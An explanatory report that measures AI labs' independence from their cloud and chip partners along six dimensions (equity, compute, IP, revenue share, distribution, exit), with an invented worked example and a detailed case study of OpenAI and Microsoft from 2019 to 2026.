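# How independent AI labs are from the companies that supply their computing power and own their shares

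## What independence means for an AI lab, and six ways to measure it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models close to the limit of what anyone can currently build. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which most labs rent, mainly from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These three companies also own parts of the labs they supply, sell the labs' models to their own customers and build rival models. A *compute partner* is a company that supplies a lab with chips or cloud capacity under a long-term contract and usually owns part of the lab.

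A lab is independent of its compute partner to the extent that it can make a decision the partner dislikes and keep operating afterwards. Its independence can vary from one decision to the next. A partner with no vote may still run nearly every chip the lab uses.

### Why sales do not cover the computing bill

A lab pays for months of training before a model earns anything, then pays again for the chips that answer each customer's request. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected the cost to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. His remark appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission.

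Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). OpenAI took in $13.1 billion that year and paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, according to leaked accounts cited in *OpenAI*, by the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes (2026). Anthropic's ratio had improved by the first half of 2026, when compute cost it about $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. But Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts its compute costs for the third quarter alone at nearly $10 billion.

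So a successful lab's sales can now pay for the chips it is using, but it is harder to pay for the capacity it must reserve before it knows how many customers it will have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $70.7 billion of purchase and lease obligations due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, more than four times its revenue for the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Fast growth may cover much of this spending, but someone has to bear the risk that it won't.

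Suppliers are obvious candidates to invest in AI labs, because they have cash and control the scarce computing power that the labs need the cash to buy. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still fall short of demand.

### How a compute-for-equity deal works

First, the supplier promises money, in cash or in credits that can be spent only on its own cloud. It may pay in instalments and attach conditions to the later ones. For example, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

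In return, the lab gives the supplier a claim on itself, often as *non-voting shares*, which give the holder a share of the lab's profits and value but generally no vote. The claim can also be a *convertible note*, a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms.

The lab also signs a cloud contract, usually with a *minimum spending commitment* (or "take-or-pay"), a sum it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The lab's income can fall while this bill stays fixed, because its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

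The lab then pays its cloud bills out of the investment, and the supplier records the payments as sales, an arrangement called *circular spending*. The lab gets real computing power, and the supplier has to build and run real data centres. But the headline investment overstates how much the supplier could lose. One cloud provider in the FTC study noted internally that if its lab ran out of money, the provider could resell the equipment's capacity or use it itself. The headline investment also overstates the lab's freedom, because the lab can spend much of the cash only with the supplier.

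In a newer arrangement, a lab gets chips without giving up shares but commits to years of fixed rent. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a separate company that borrows from institutional investors, buys chips and leases them to the lab. The company repays the debt from the lease payments, and a supplier promises to absorb part of the loss if the lab stops paying.

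### What independence protects

Suppose a lab's new model fails a safety test a month before launch. The lab wants to wait, but its partner has already planned a product around the model. Or suppose a government agency that is a major customer of the partner wants to use the model for surveillance, and the lab would rather refuse. In both cases, the outcome depends partly on what the partner can do if the lab delays or refuses.

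A lab's independence also depends on who controls its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, train it further or remove its safeguards, so a lab that has handed over its weights can no longer withdraw the model by itself.

A lab may also have a mission that costs money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives directors legal protection when they make an expensive decision, but the company still has to pay its cloud bills.

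Independence is different from safety. An independent lab can rush a release that a cautious partner, concerned about its reputation, might have slowed down. But independence determines whether a lab makes its own decisions, and its safety promises mean little if it doesn't.

### Power on paper and power in practice

*Formal control* is power that comes from shares, votes, board seats or contracts. *Practical influence* is the power a partner has because the lab needs it, whether or not any document grants that power. Lawyers can identify formal control by reading the documents, but identifying practical influence takes some theory.

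The core idea comes from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who argued in 1962 that A depends more on B the more A wants what B provides, and less the more easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. A lab can therefore weaken a partner's hold by needing less (through more efficient models, for example), finding a second supplier, making the partner want the relationship more, or leaving the partner with fewer alternatives.

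Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik developed this into a theory of organisations, *resource dependence*, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their theory, an organisation depends more on a supplier when the resource is important, the supplier has more discretion over its allocation and use, and there are fewer alternatives. They also distinguished a resource's share of the budget from its criticality, meaning whether the organisation can function without it. Compute takes up a large share of an AI lab's budget and is also critical, because a lab without chips has no product.

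A lab's dependence on a supplier can grow over time, which economists study as the *hold-up problem*. Oliver Williamson observed that a buyer may choose among many suppliers before signing and then find itself tied to one, because both sides have made investments worth much less elsewhere. A lab that has tuned its software to one partner's chips is in this position. At renewal, the partner can raise its price by nearly the cost of moving before the lab has reason to leave. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) explained why a better contract cannot fully solve this. No contract covers every event, and the owner of the asset decides what happens in the cases left out. Here that is the partner, which owns the data centre. Because both sides can anticipate this, each may also invest less in the relationship than would suit them both.

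Suppliers can also depend on labs. One cloud provider in the FTC study saw its partner lab as a "bridge" until the provider's own models became competitive, and at least one wanted to make sure that a major lab did not train only on a rival's chips. Suppliers that guarantee a lab's debts have a direct interest in its survival. For example, Epoch AI gives a reported maximum exposure of $29 billion for the chip designer Broadcom in a single Anthropic financing. This dependence gives a lab little leverage while chips are scarce, because the supplier can rent the capacity to someone else if the lab leaves, but in a glut a threat to leave would alarm the supplier.

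### The six dimensions

A constraint is *weak* if the lab can act against its partner's wishes and lose little by doing so. It is *moderate* if the lab can act only after a delay, a payment or a concession. It is *strong* if the lab needs the partner's consent, or could not survive the partner's response. These levels apply to six parts of the relationship as follows.

| Dimension | Questions to ask | Documents | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
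|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity and board rights | Who votes, who picks directors, and what can the partner block? | Charter, shareholder agreements, prospectus | Non-voting stake, no board seat | Votes or a minority of board seats, no veto | Board majority or a veto over major decisions |
| Compute sourcing | How much comes from one supplier? What does the lab owe regardless of use? How long would a move take? | Cloud, chip and lease contracts; notes to the accounts | Several suppliers, each replaceable | One main supplier and a usable second | A supplier the lab could not replace in time to keep operating |
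| Intellectual-property rights | May the partner use, copy or build on the models? Does the right outlast the deal? | Licence agreements | Partner only hosts the models for customers | Partner may use them in its own products for a fixed term | Partner may develop the weights further, or holds an exclusive licence |
| Revenue sharing | What percentage, of which sales, until when? | Revenue-share and reseller agreements | A fee on sales the partner brings in | A share of all sales, with a cap or end date | A large share of all sales, with neither |
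| Distribution | Who reaches the customers? May the lab sell elsewhere, and first? | Marketplace terms, product announcements | Lab sells directly and through rival clouds | Partner has equal-treatment rights or brings in much of the revenue | Partner has sole selling rights or brings in most of the revenue |
| Exit options | Can the lab list its shares, merge, sell itself or change partner? | Investor agreements, termination clauses, loan terms | Lab can leave cheaply | Partner has a first claim on a sale, or leaving is expensive | Leaving needs consent or would ruin the lab |

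The rights attached to a stake are a better measure of a lab's independence than the size of the stake. An *ownership cap*, a contractual limit on the share an investor may hold, keeps a partner from gradually gaining control as it invests more. By contrast, a *veto over major decisions* lets a partner block acts such as a merger, a restructuring or a dissolution, even if it has no board seat.

The share of a lab's computing power that comes from one supplier is a somewhat misleading measure of independence, because it leaves out how long the lab would take to switch. A lab that buys 70% of its capacity from one company but could move in a month is more independent than one that buys 40% from one company and would need two years to move.

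Intellectual-property rights can also change when a specified event occurs. Under the *AGI clause* in the contracts between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft's rights would change upon a declaration of artificial general intelligence, which is very roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

A *revenue share* is a fixed percentage of one party's sales that it pays to the other. It may cover sales the partner had no part in, unlike the fee a provider keeps on sales through its *cloud marketplace*, the shop where its cloud customers buy a lab's models. *Exclusivity*, a promise to buy from, sell through or license to only one partner, can appear in several of the dimensions. Milder terms can also restrict a lab's decisions. Under at least one partnership in the FTC study, the lab could not release a new model on its own before launching it on the partner's cloud, which would rule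 out a cautious first release to only the lab's own customers.

Exit terms often become visible only when someone tries to leave. A *right of first refusal* lets the partner take a deal by matching an outsider's offer, which can discourage outsiders from bidding. A lab's leaders and staff can also leave without the lab being sold. In a *hiring-and-licensing deal*, a larger company hires them and licenses the lab's technology instead of buying the lab.

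Most of these documents are private, so outsiders depend on leaks, regulators and stock-market filings. A filing can settle questions that reporters have guessed at for years. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, states that its Class N shares generally have no votes and that "strategic business partners" are their main holders. That answers a question about formal control, but the best evidence of practical influence is usually what happened when a lab and its partner disagreed.

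### One invented lab, with numbers

In an invented example, a cloud company called Basalt lends $8 billion to Larch, an AI lab worth $24 billion, through a convertible note. Full conversion would give Basalt 25% of the enlarged company ($8 billion out of $32 billion). An ownership cap of 20% stops the conversion at $6 billion ($6 billion out of $30 billion), and the other $2 billion remains a loan. Basalt's equity and board rights are strongly constrained, because its stake is capped, its shares carry no votes and it has no board seat. But the contract lets it veto any merger, restructuring or dissolution.

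Larch spends $3 billion a year on compute, including $2.5 billion with Basalt under a four-year, $10 billion minimum commitment. In a little over three years, it will have paid Basalt as much as the $8 billion Basalt put in. If serving Larch costs Basalt 60 cents per dollar billed, Basalt will spend another $6 billion over the four years, for a total of $14 billion, and collect $10 billion. For a net $4 billion, it gets shares priced at $6 billion and a $2 billion loan to Larch. Replacing Basalt would take Larch a year, during which it could not serve most of its customers, so its dependence on Basalt for compute sourcing is also strong. Moving would cost another $600 million, so Basalt could raise the price of a four-year renewal by almost $150 million a year before leaving made financial sense.

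The remaining terms constrain Larch less. Basalt may use Larch's models only to host them for customers, which is a weak constraint. Of Larch's $2 billion in annual sales, $700 million goes through Basalt's marketplace. Basalt keeps a fifth of those marketplace sales, or $140 million, and nothing from the rest, so revenue sharing is also a weak constraint. Larch must offer each new model on Basalt's cloud the same day it first offers it elsewhere, which makes distribution a moderate constraint. Larch may list its shares whenever it likes, but Basalt has a right of first refusal if Larch sells itself, so the constraint on exit options is moderate.

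With $800 million of other costs, Larch loses about $1.9 billion a year, so Basalt's $8 billion would last roughly four years. Delaying a release at a cost of $400 million in sales would use up two and a half months of that money. Turning away a direct customer worth $300 million a year would shorten the four years by more than six months. Larch can afford either decision, though probably not many like them. But however much cash it has, it needs Basalt's signature to place itself under a non-profit to protect its mission.

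### Why an average misleads

It is safer to start from a particular decision and look for the tightest constraint on it than to average a lab's ratings across the six dimensions. Freedom on one dimension does not necessarily make up for a constraint on another. A generous revenue share, for example, does not remove a veto. If weak counts as 1, moderate as 2 and strong as 3, Larch averages exactly 2, the same as a lab with a moderate constraint on all six dimensions. But that lab can restructure immediately and survive the loss of any one supplier, while Larch can do neither.

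Investors have already tried a weighted score. *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, March 2026), written for the financial data firm PitchBook, rates five private companies on "AI business quality". Two of its five components come close to measuring independence. "Computing independence", with 15% of the weight, runs from reliance on a single provider (1) to fully owned infrastructure (10). "Governance optionality", with 20%, runs from structural obstacles or one-person control to a clean structure ready for a stock-market listing. The other 65% covers capital efficiency, revenue quality and the durability of competitive advantages.

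Rolfes tested other weights, including one set that raised computing to 25%. Databricks, a data-software company, stayed first, Anthropic second, and Safe Superintelligence, a research lab without revenue, last. This consistency supports the ranking as a measure of business quality, but it doesn't test independence because the other components still dominate the score. Ranking the companies on only the two relevant scores, in their original 15-to-20 proportion, gives a different order.

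| Company | Overall score | Computing | Governance | The two combined | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | 8.7 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 | 8 |
| xAI | 5.4 | 9 | 5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 7.4 | 5 | 7 | 6.1 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5 | 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2.3 | 3 | 5 | 4.1 | 3 |

Elon Musk's xAI moves ahead of Anthropic, as it does whenever computing gets more than a third of the combined weight. It comes second because it has plenty of chips, even though the rocket company SpaceX had bought it outright a month before the ratings came out and Rolfes himself writes that it had no independent governance levers left. Taking the lower of the two scores removes xAI's lead but still leaves it level with Anthropic, because its governance score is 5, which is hard to reconcile with having no independent governance.

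The problem, then, is more with what the scores measure than with how they are weighted. Anthropic lost governance points after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US government banned federal use of its technology. The deduction makes sense for an investor worried about a share sale, but a measure of independence should not take points from a lab for acting independently.

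The computing score has a similar problem. In *Anthropic*, Rolfes (2026) raised the company's score from 5 to 8 in June 2026 because of a contract for SpaceX's chips at $1.25 billion a month. He reasoned that a contracted cost is easier to analyse than fluctuating market prices. An extra supplier does make the company less dependent on its existing ones, but SpaceX is a direct competitor, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, and Rolfes estimates that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

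## OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2023: a veto without a board seat

Most of what outsiders know about the early contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) described OpenAI as an independent charity that was fast becoming a for-profit subsidiary of Microsoft.

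Musk's lawyers filed internal emails, text messages and depositions as exhibits, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from the case. The lawyers chose these exhibits to support his claims, so they probably make Microsoft look more dominant than a complete record would. The exhibits are good evidence of what the contracts allowed and who wrote what on a given day, but weaker evidence of how the two companies usually dealt with each other.

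### How OpenAI came to need one supplier

In its first years, OpenAI changed cloud suppliers without much trouble. In 2016 it ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. It moved to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, after its co-founder Sam Altman negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of computing over three years.

In 2017 OpenAI wanted far more computing power from Microsoft to train a system that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. Altman put the cost at around $300 million at Azure's list prices, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure*. The head of Azure replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to be worthwhile. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the work to Google. Microsoft's chief technology officer,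 Kevin Scott, later complained that OpenAI treated his company as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", meaning interchangeable chips. This arrangement suited OpenAI because it could switch suppliers.

Donations could not cover OpenAI's growing need for computing power. OpenAI (2025) told the court in its answer to Musk that the Dota project had shown that more computing power kept producing better results, with no limit in sight, and that it would cost billions of dollars a year. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, from 2018. The founders estimated that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cost $10 billion, far more than donors had given.

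Microsoft's interest had grown too. In June 2019 Scott wrote to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI.

### The 2019 contract and its veto

OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its non-profit to raise money from investors. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Investors could earn returns up to a fixed cap, and any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In return it got a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing.

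The cap on returns did not worry Microsoft much. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn more from Azure sales. Those sales had no cap and would grow with OpenAI's need for computing power.

The contract also let Microsoft block "Major Decisions", which, according to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, included changes to the company's structure, distributions to its partners, and any merger or dissolution. OpenAI's for-profit was a limited partnership, in which the limited partners supply money but don't run the business. A major decision needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so no majority could form without it.

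If $1 billion was 85% of the money, the other limited partners had put in about $176 million. They could not approve or block anything on their own. To push Microsoft's share below half, they would have had to invest over $820 million more while Microsoft added nothing. Instead, Microsoft raised its total to about $13 billion by early 2023. The voting rule therefore gave Microsoft a veto, although it appeared neutral between investors.

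Michael Wetter, an executive in Microsoft's corporate development team, testified that the company had "zero voting rights" and no role. It also had no board seat. His account can be true even though Microsoft held a veto, because two separate groups made decisions at OpenAI. The non-profit's board could dismiss the chief executive or hold back a model, and Microsoft had no vote there. Microsoft's veto applied among the investors in the for-profit company, and the known list of major decisions is mostly about the company's structure and money. Microsoft could therefore block a change to OpenAI's structure, but it could not order OpenAI to launch a product or keep a chief executive.

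Wetter also confirmed that Microsoft's approval rights covered turning the for-profit into a public benefit corporation, which is why OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement when it restructured in 2025.

### The AGI clause as OpenAI first described it

OpenAI's board had its own formal power over Microsoft. When OpenAI announced the 2019 deal, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence did not cover AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

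According to The Information, Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that AI had reached the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI). This condition gave the board wide discretion, because the charter's definition of AGI includes no method for measuring "most economically valuable work" and names no one to check the measurement. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the condition in 2019, since most people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

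The definition of AGI had changed by the end of 2023. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison quotes a report on an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies. Under the agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That was about $100 billion, fifty times OpenAI's 2023 revenue.

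The new test was much safer for Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could no longer rely on a judgement about intelligence alone. GeekWire reported from the trial that in January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the $13 billion the company would have invested. A footnote described a 20% annual increase from 2025, which could roughly double that return within four years. OpenAI could therefore cut Microsoft off only once its systems were capable of earning about as much as Microsoft hoped to make. The two companies could still dispute whether the test had been met, because it depended on what the systems were able to earn, not on what they had earned.

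### The later investments and the pressure for revenue

In September 2020 Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and Musk wrote on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. The next month Microsoft's executives discussed the perception that they were "effectively owning" the lab. Nadella said they needed to think about Musk's view.

A few months later OpenAI needed more money. In February 2021, during talks over a new investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" and wanted to make Microsoft "a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed a deal for up to $2 billion in March but did not disclose it until January 2023, so for almost two years the public could not know how much OpenAI relied on a single investor.

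The clearest evidence of commercial pressure comes from the 2022 notes of Mira Murati, who then ran applied AI and partnerships at OpenAI. According to her notes, the goal people at the company cited most that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach it to justify the next investment, which could be as much as $10 billion. OpenAI hired more sales staff and expanded its business with large companies.

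Murati was reporting Altman's words, so her testimony is second-hand evidence of what Microsoft demanded, and Altman may have found it convenient to attribute an unpopular target to an investor. But she saw the effect inside OpenAI first-hand: a sales target had become the most prominent goal of a lab controlled by a non-profit. Investors commonly ask for sales before they put in more money, and Microsoft could do so without any special contractual right as long as OpenAI had no comparable source of computing power.

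Microsoft also worried about depending on OpenAI. In April 2022, while preparing the $10 billion investment, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and the software turned out to be the better business. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and handing over much of its core development work. Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so its own AI teams went without scarce chips. Nadella therefore wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property and kept building Microsoft's own expertise.

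ChatGPT's success in late 2022 strengthened OpenAI's commercial position but increased its need for chips. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for it. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month but could be flexible, and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella answered that sooner was best. This exchange is rather weak evidence of pressure, because Altman already wanted to charge. The service had reached its limit of 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. The exchange does show that Altman consulted his compute partner about the timing of a product. Two members of OpenAI's own board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on social media.

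Microsoft made the $10 billion investment that same January, and the paid version of ChatGPT followed on 1 February.

### Five days in November 2023

Ten months later, OpenAI's board made a decision that Microsoft strongly disliked. This episode is the best available test of how much practical influence Microsoft had.

On Thursday 16 November the board told Murati, by then chief technology officer, that it would dismiss Altman and make her interim chief executive. The directors behind the decision were Toner, McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. They did not consult Microsoft. Murati called Nadella and Scott on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director, and he resigned from the company within hours.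 The head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a few other researchers had also resigned by the end of the night.

Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had an idea. By 8:25 that evening, Smith had a plan for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., with papers ready to file when the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft would fund it and support Altman "in whatever way is needed". The company estimated that taking in OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested OpenAI shares would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI.

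On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. On Monday most of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the board resigned.

On Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and a new board. He discussed candidates with Nadella, Scott and Smith in a text thread, which the court first released with the names blacked out. GeekWire later published many of the names. Nadella and Scott opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Scott gave her a "strong strong no". Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a games executive, but stopped after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board later.

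Microsoft did not win every argument. Altman proposed a board of D'Angelo, software executive Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Smith thought Summers was too unpredictable and called the choice too risky. Altman said he could accept the choice and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under the board he had proposed.

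### Whether Microsoft or the employees decided it

The case for Microsoft's influence rests mainly on its offer and the text messages. *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (Axios, 2024) describes the company as a key behind-the-scenes force in Altman's return and in the changes to OpenAI's governance. *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft* (Meyer, 2023) appeared within a day of the result. Altman also sought Microsoft's approval of prospective directors of the non-profit, although Microsoft had no vote there. Both candidates with ties to Microsoft's rivals dropped out.

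But Microsoft may not have caused the outcome, even though it suited the company. Employees had begun resigning on Friday, a day before Smith's plan was ready. Nadella testified that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", and that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to join a competitor. The American Bazaar reports his fear that they would leave "en masse", which would have hurt Microsoft as well as OpenAI. On this account, he was responding to the resignations and the risk of more.

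Nadella had an obvious reason to say so, since Musk was suing Microsoft for having had too much influence. An email that Scott sent to colleagues that weekend is more persuasive. He wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. Scott was not preparing for a trial when he wrote it. The email supports the employees' importance even though it comes from a set of exhibits that Musk's lawyers chose to show Microsoft's importance.

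Most plausibly, the employees made the board's position impossible, and Microsoft made it easier for them to carry out their threat to leave. Staff who left on their own risked losing valuable shares and would have had to find another employer with enough chips to continue their research. Microsoft could offer both money and chips. Without the staff, however, its new subsidiary would have gained it little more than Altman, at great expense. If the researchers had stayed, the board could probably have withstood Microsoft's anger, at least for a while. GeekWire's account of the messages contains no threat by Microsoft to cut off OpenAI's computing power, but the directors already knew that Microsoft owned the data centres.

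Microsoft seems to have been able to keep people connected with its competitors off OpenAI's new board, but not to choose the directors. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that Altman and others at OpenAI had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Formally, that was true, but Altman was trying to rescue a company that bought its computing from Microsoft, and he was unlikely to ignore Nadella. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people Nadella suggested had a background in safety, Nadella replied that safety had not been the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

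OpenAI failed this test of independence because it could not have kept operating if its board's decision had stood. A lab with no compute partner might also have failed if its staff were equally loyal to the chief executive. Britain's competition authority later concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it.

The crisis gave Microsoft slightly more formal access. *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) reported that the plan in late November was to enlarge the board without giving seats to Microsoft or other investors. Microsoft then pushed for and got an observer's seat, which let its executive Dee Templeton attend board meetings without a vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in OpenAI's direction. US antitrust officials were raising concerns about such arrangements at the time (Fortune,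 2025).

### The verdict

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a jury should hear Elon Musk's claim that Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's duties to donors. She found "considerable evidence" for jurors to consider on whether Microsoft had actually known of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). She threw out a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense.

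By the end of the trial, Musk was seeking up to $134 billion for OpenAI's non-profit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. Microsoft's lawyer told the jury that his client had barely featured in the trial and that they all knew why, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

On 18 May 2026 the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026), including the claim against Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Because the jurors decided on timing, they did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The documents and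 sworn testimony remain useful, but no court has decided which side interpreted them correctly.

### OpenAI's independence at the end of 2023

| Dimension | Constraint | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equity and board rights | Strong | No board vote, but a veto over major decisions |
| Compute sourcing | Strong | One supplier, with exclusive rights |
| Intellectual-property rights | Strong | Exclusive licence, with access until 2030 or AGI |
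| Revenue sharing | Moderate, with low confidence | A share of revenue with no total cap, but probably an end date |
| Distribution | Moderate | OpenAI sold directly to customers but not through rival clouds |
| Exit options | Strong | A merger, restructuring or dissolution needed Microsoft's consent |

The compute rating is the most secure, because OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company had relied on a single provider three years earlier. The revenue rating is the least secure, because it is partly inferred from later terms. In April 2026 the companies kept OpenAI's payments to Microsoft at "the same percentage" and added a total cap, which implies that there had not been one before. If the payments were originally due to stop in 2030, when Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology was also due to end, the constraint was moderate. If they had no end date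 and the percentage was large, it was strong.

Distribution falls between two levels. OpenAI had millions of its own users and sold subscriptions directly, so Microsoft was not its only route to customers. But companies could not buy OpenAI's models through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

In principle, the AGI clause could have ended Microsoft's right to OpenAI's newest models if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The clause was much less useful as a way to leave Microsoft, because OpenAI would still have needed Microsoft's data centres to run those models.

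## How OpenAI loosened its ties to Microsoft, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contracts three times between January 2025 and April 2026. Each time they published a short list of the new terms and kept the contracts private, so outsiders know roughly what changed but not the exact wording of the rights Microsoft retained.

### January 2025: permission to buy elsewhere

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank announced Stargate, a joint venture to build AI data centres in the United States. GeekWire reported that they planned to invest $100 billion at first and $500 billion over four years. Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI needed its consent. The same day, Microsoft (2025) announced that it had "approved" OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training.

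Microsoft exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. Microsoft gave up little, because it could still keep any deal it wanted and turn down those it had no chips for. OpenAI gained more, because it could now go elsewhere when Microsoft ran short. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that by that summer OpenAI also had a deal to run its services on Google's cloud.

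The other main terms were to stay in place until 2030. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, such as its assistant Copilot. Each company paid the other a share of some of its revenue. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models, remained exclusive to Azure. Microsoft also announced that OpenAI had made a large new commitment to buy Azure services, but did not give a figure.

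### October 2025: the price of a restructuring

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and it had to negotiate with Microsoft, which could veto the change.

OpenAI was in a stronger position than in earlier talks because its revenue was growing quickly and it could now buy computing power from Oracle and Google. Microsoft also stood to gain from a restructuring that made its stake more valuable. The talks still took months. One of the main obstacles was what would happen to Microsoft's rights after OpenAI achieved AGI, according to the news report *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*.

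In the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring and received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. That was more than ten times the $13 billion Microsoft had promised to invest, and well above the $92 billion return its president projected in 2023. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, in which other investors bought shares.

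OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could now choose any supplier for new capacity. OpenAI had to make the Azure purchases whichever suppliers it chose, and that guarantee was probably worth more to Microsoft than the right to match other companies' offers.

The new contract extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products from 2030 to 2032. It also gave Microsoft the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, which suggests that the old contract had restricted this.

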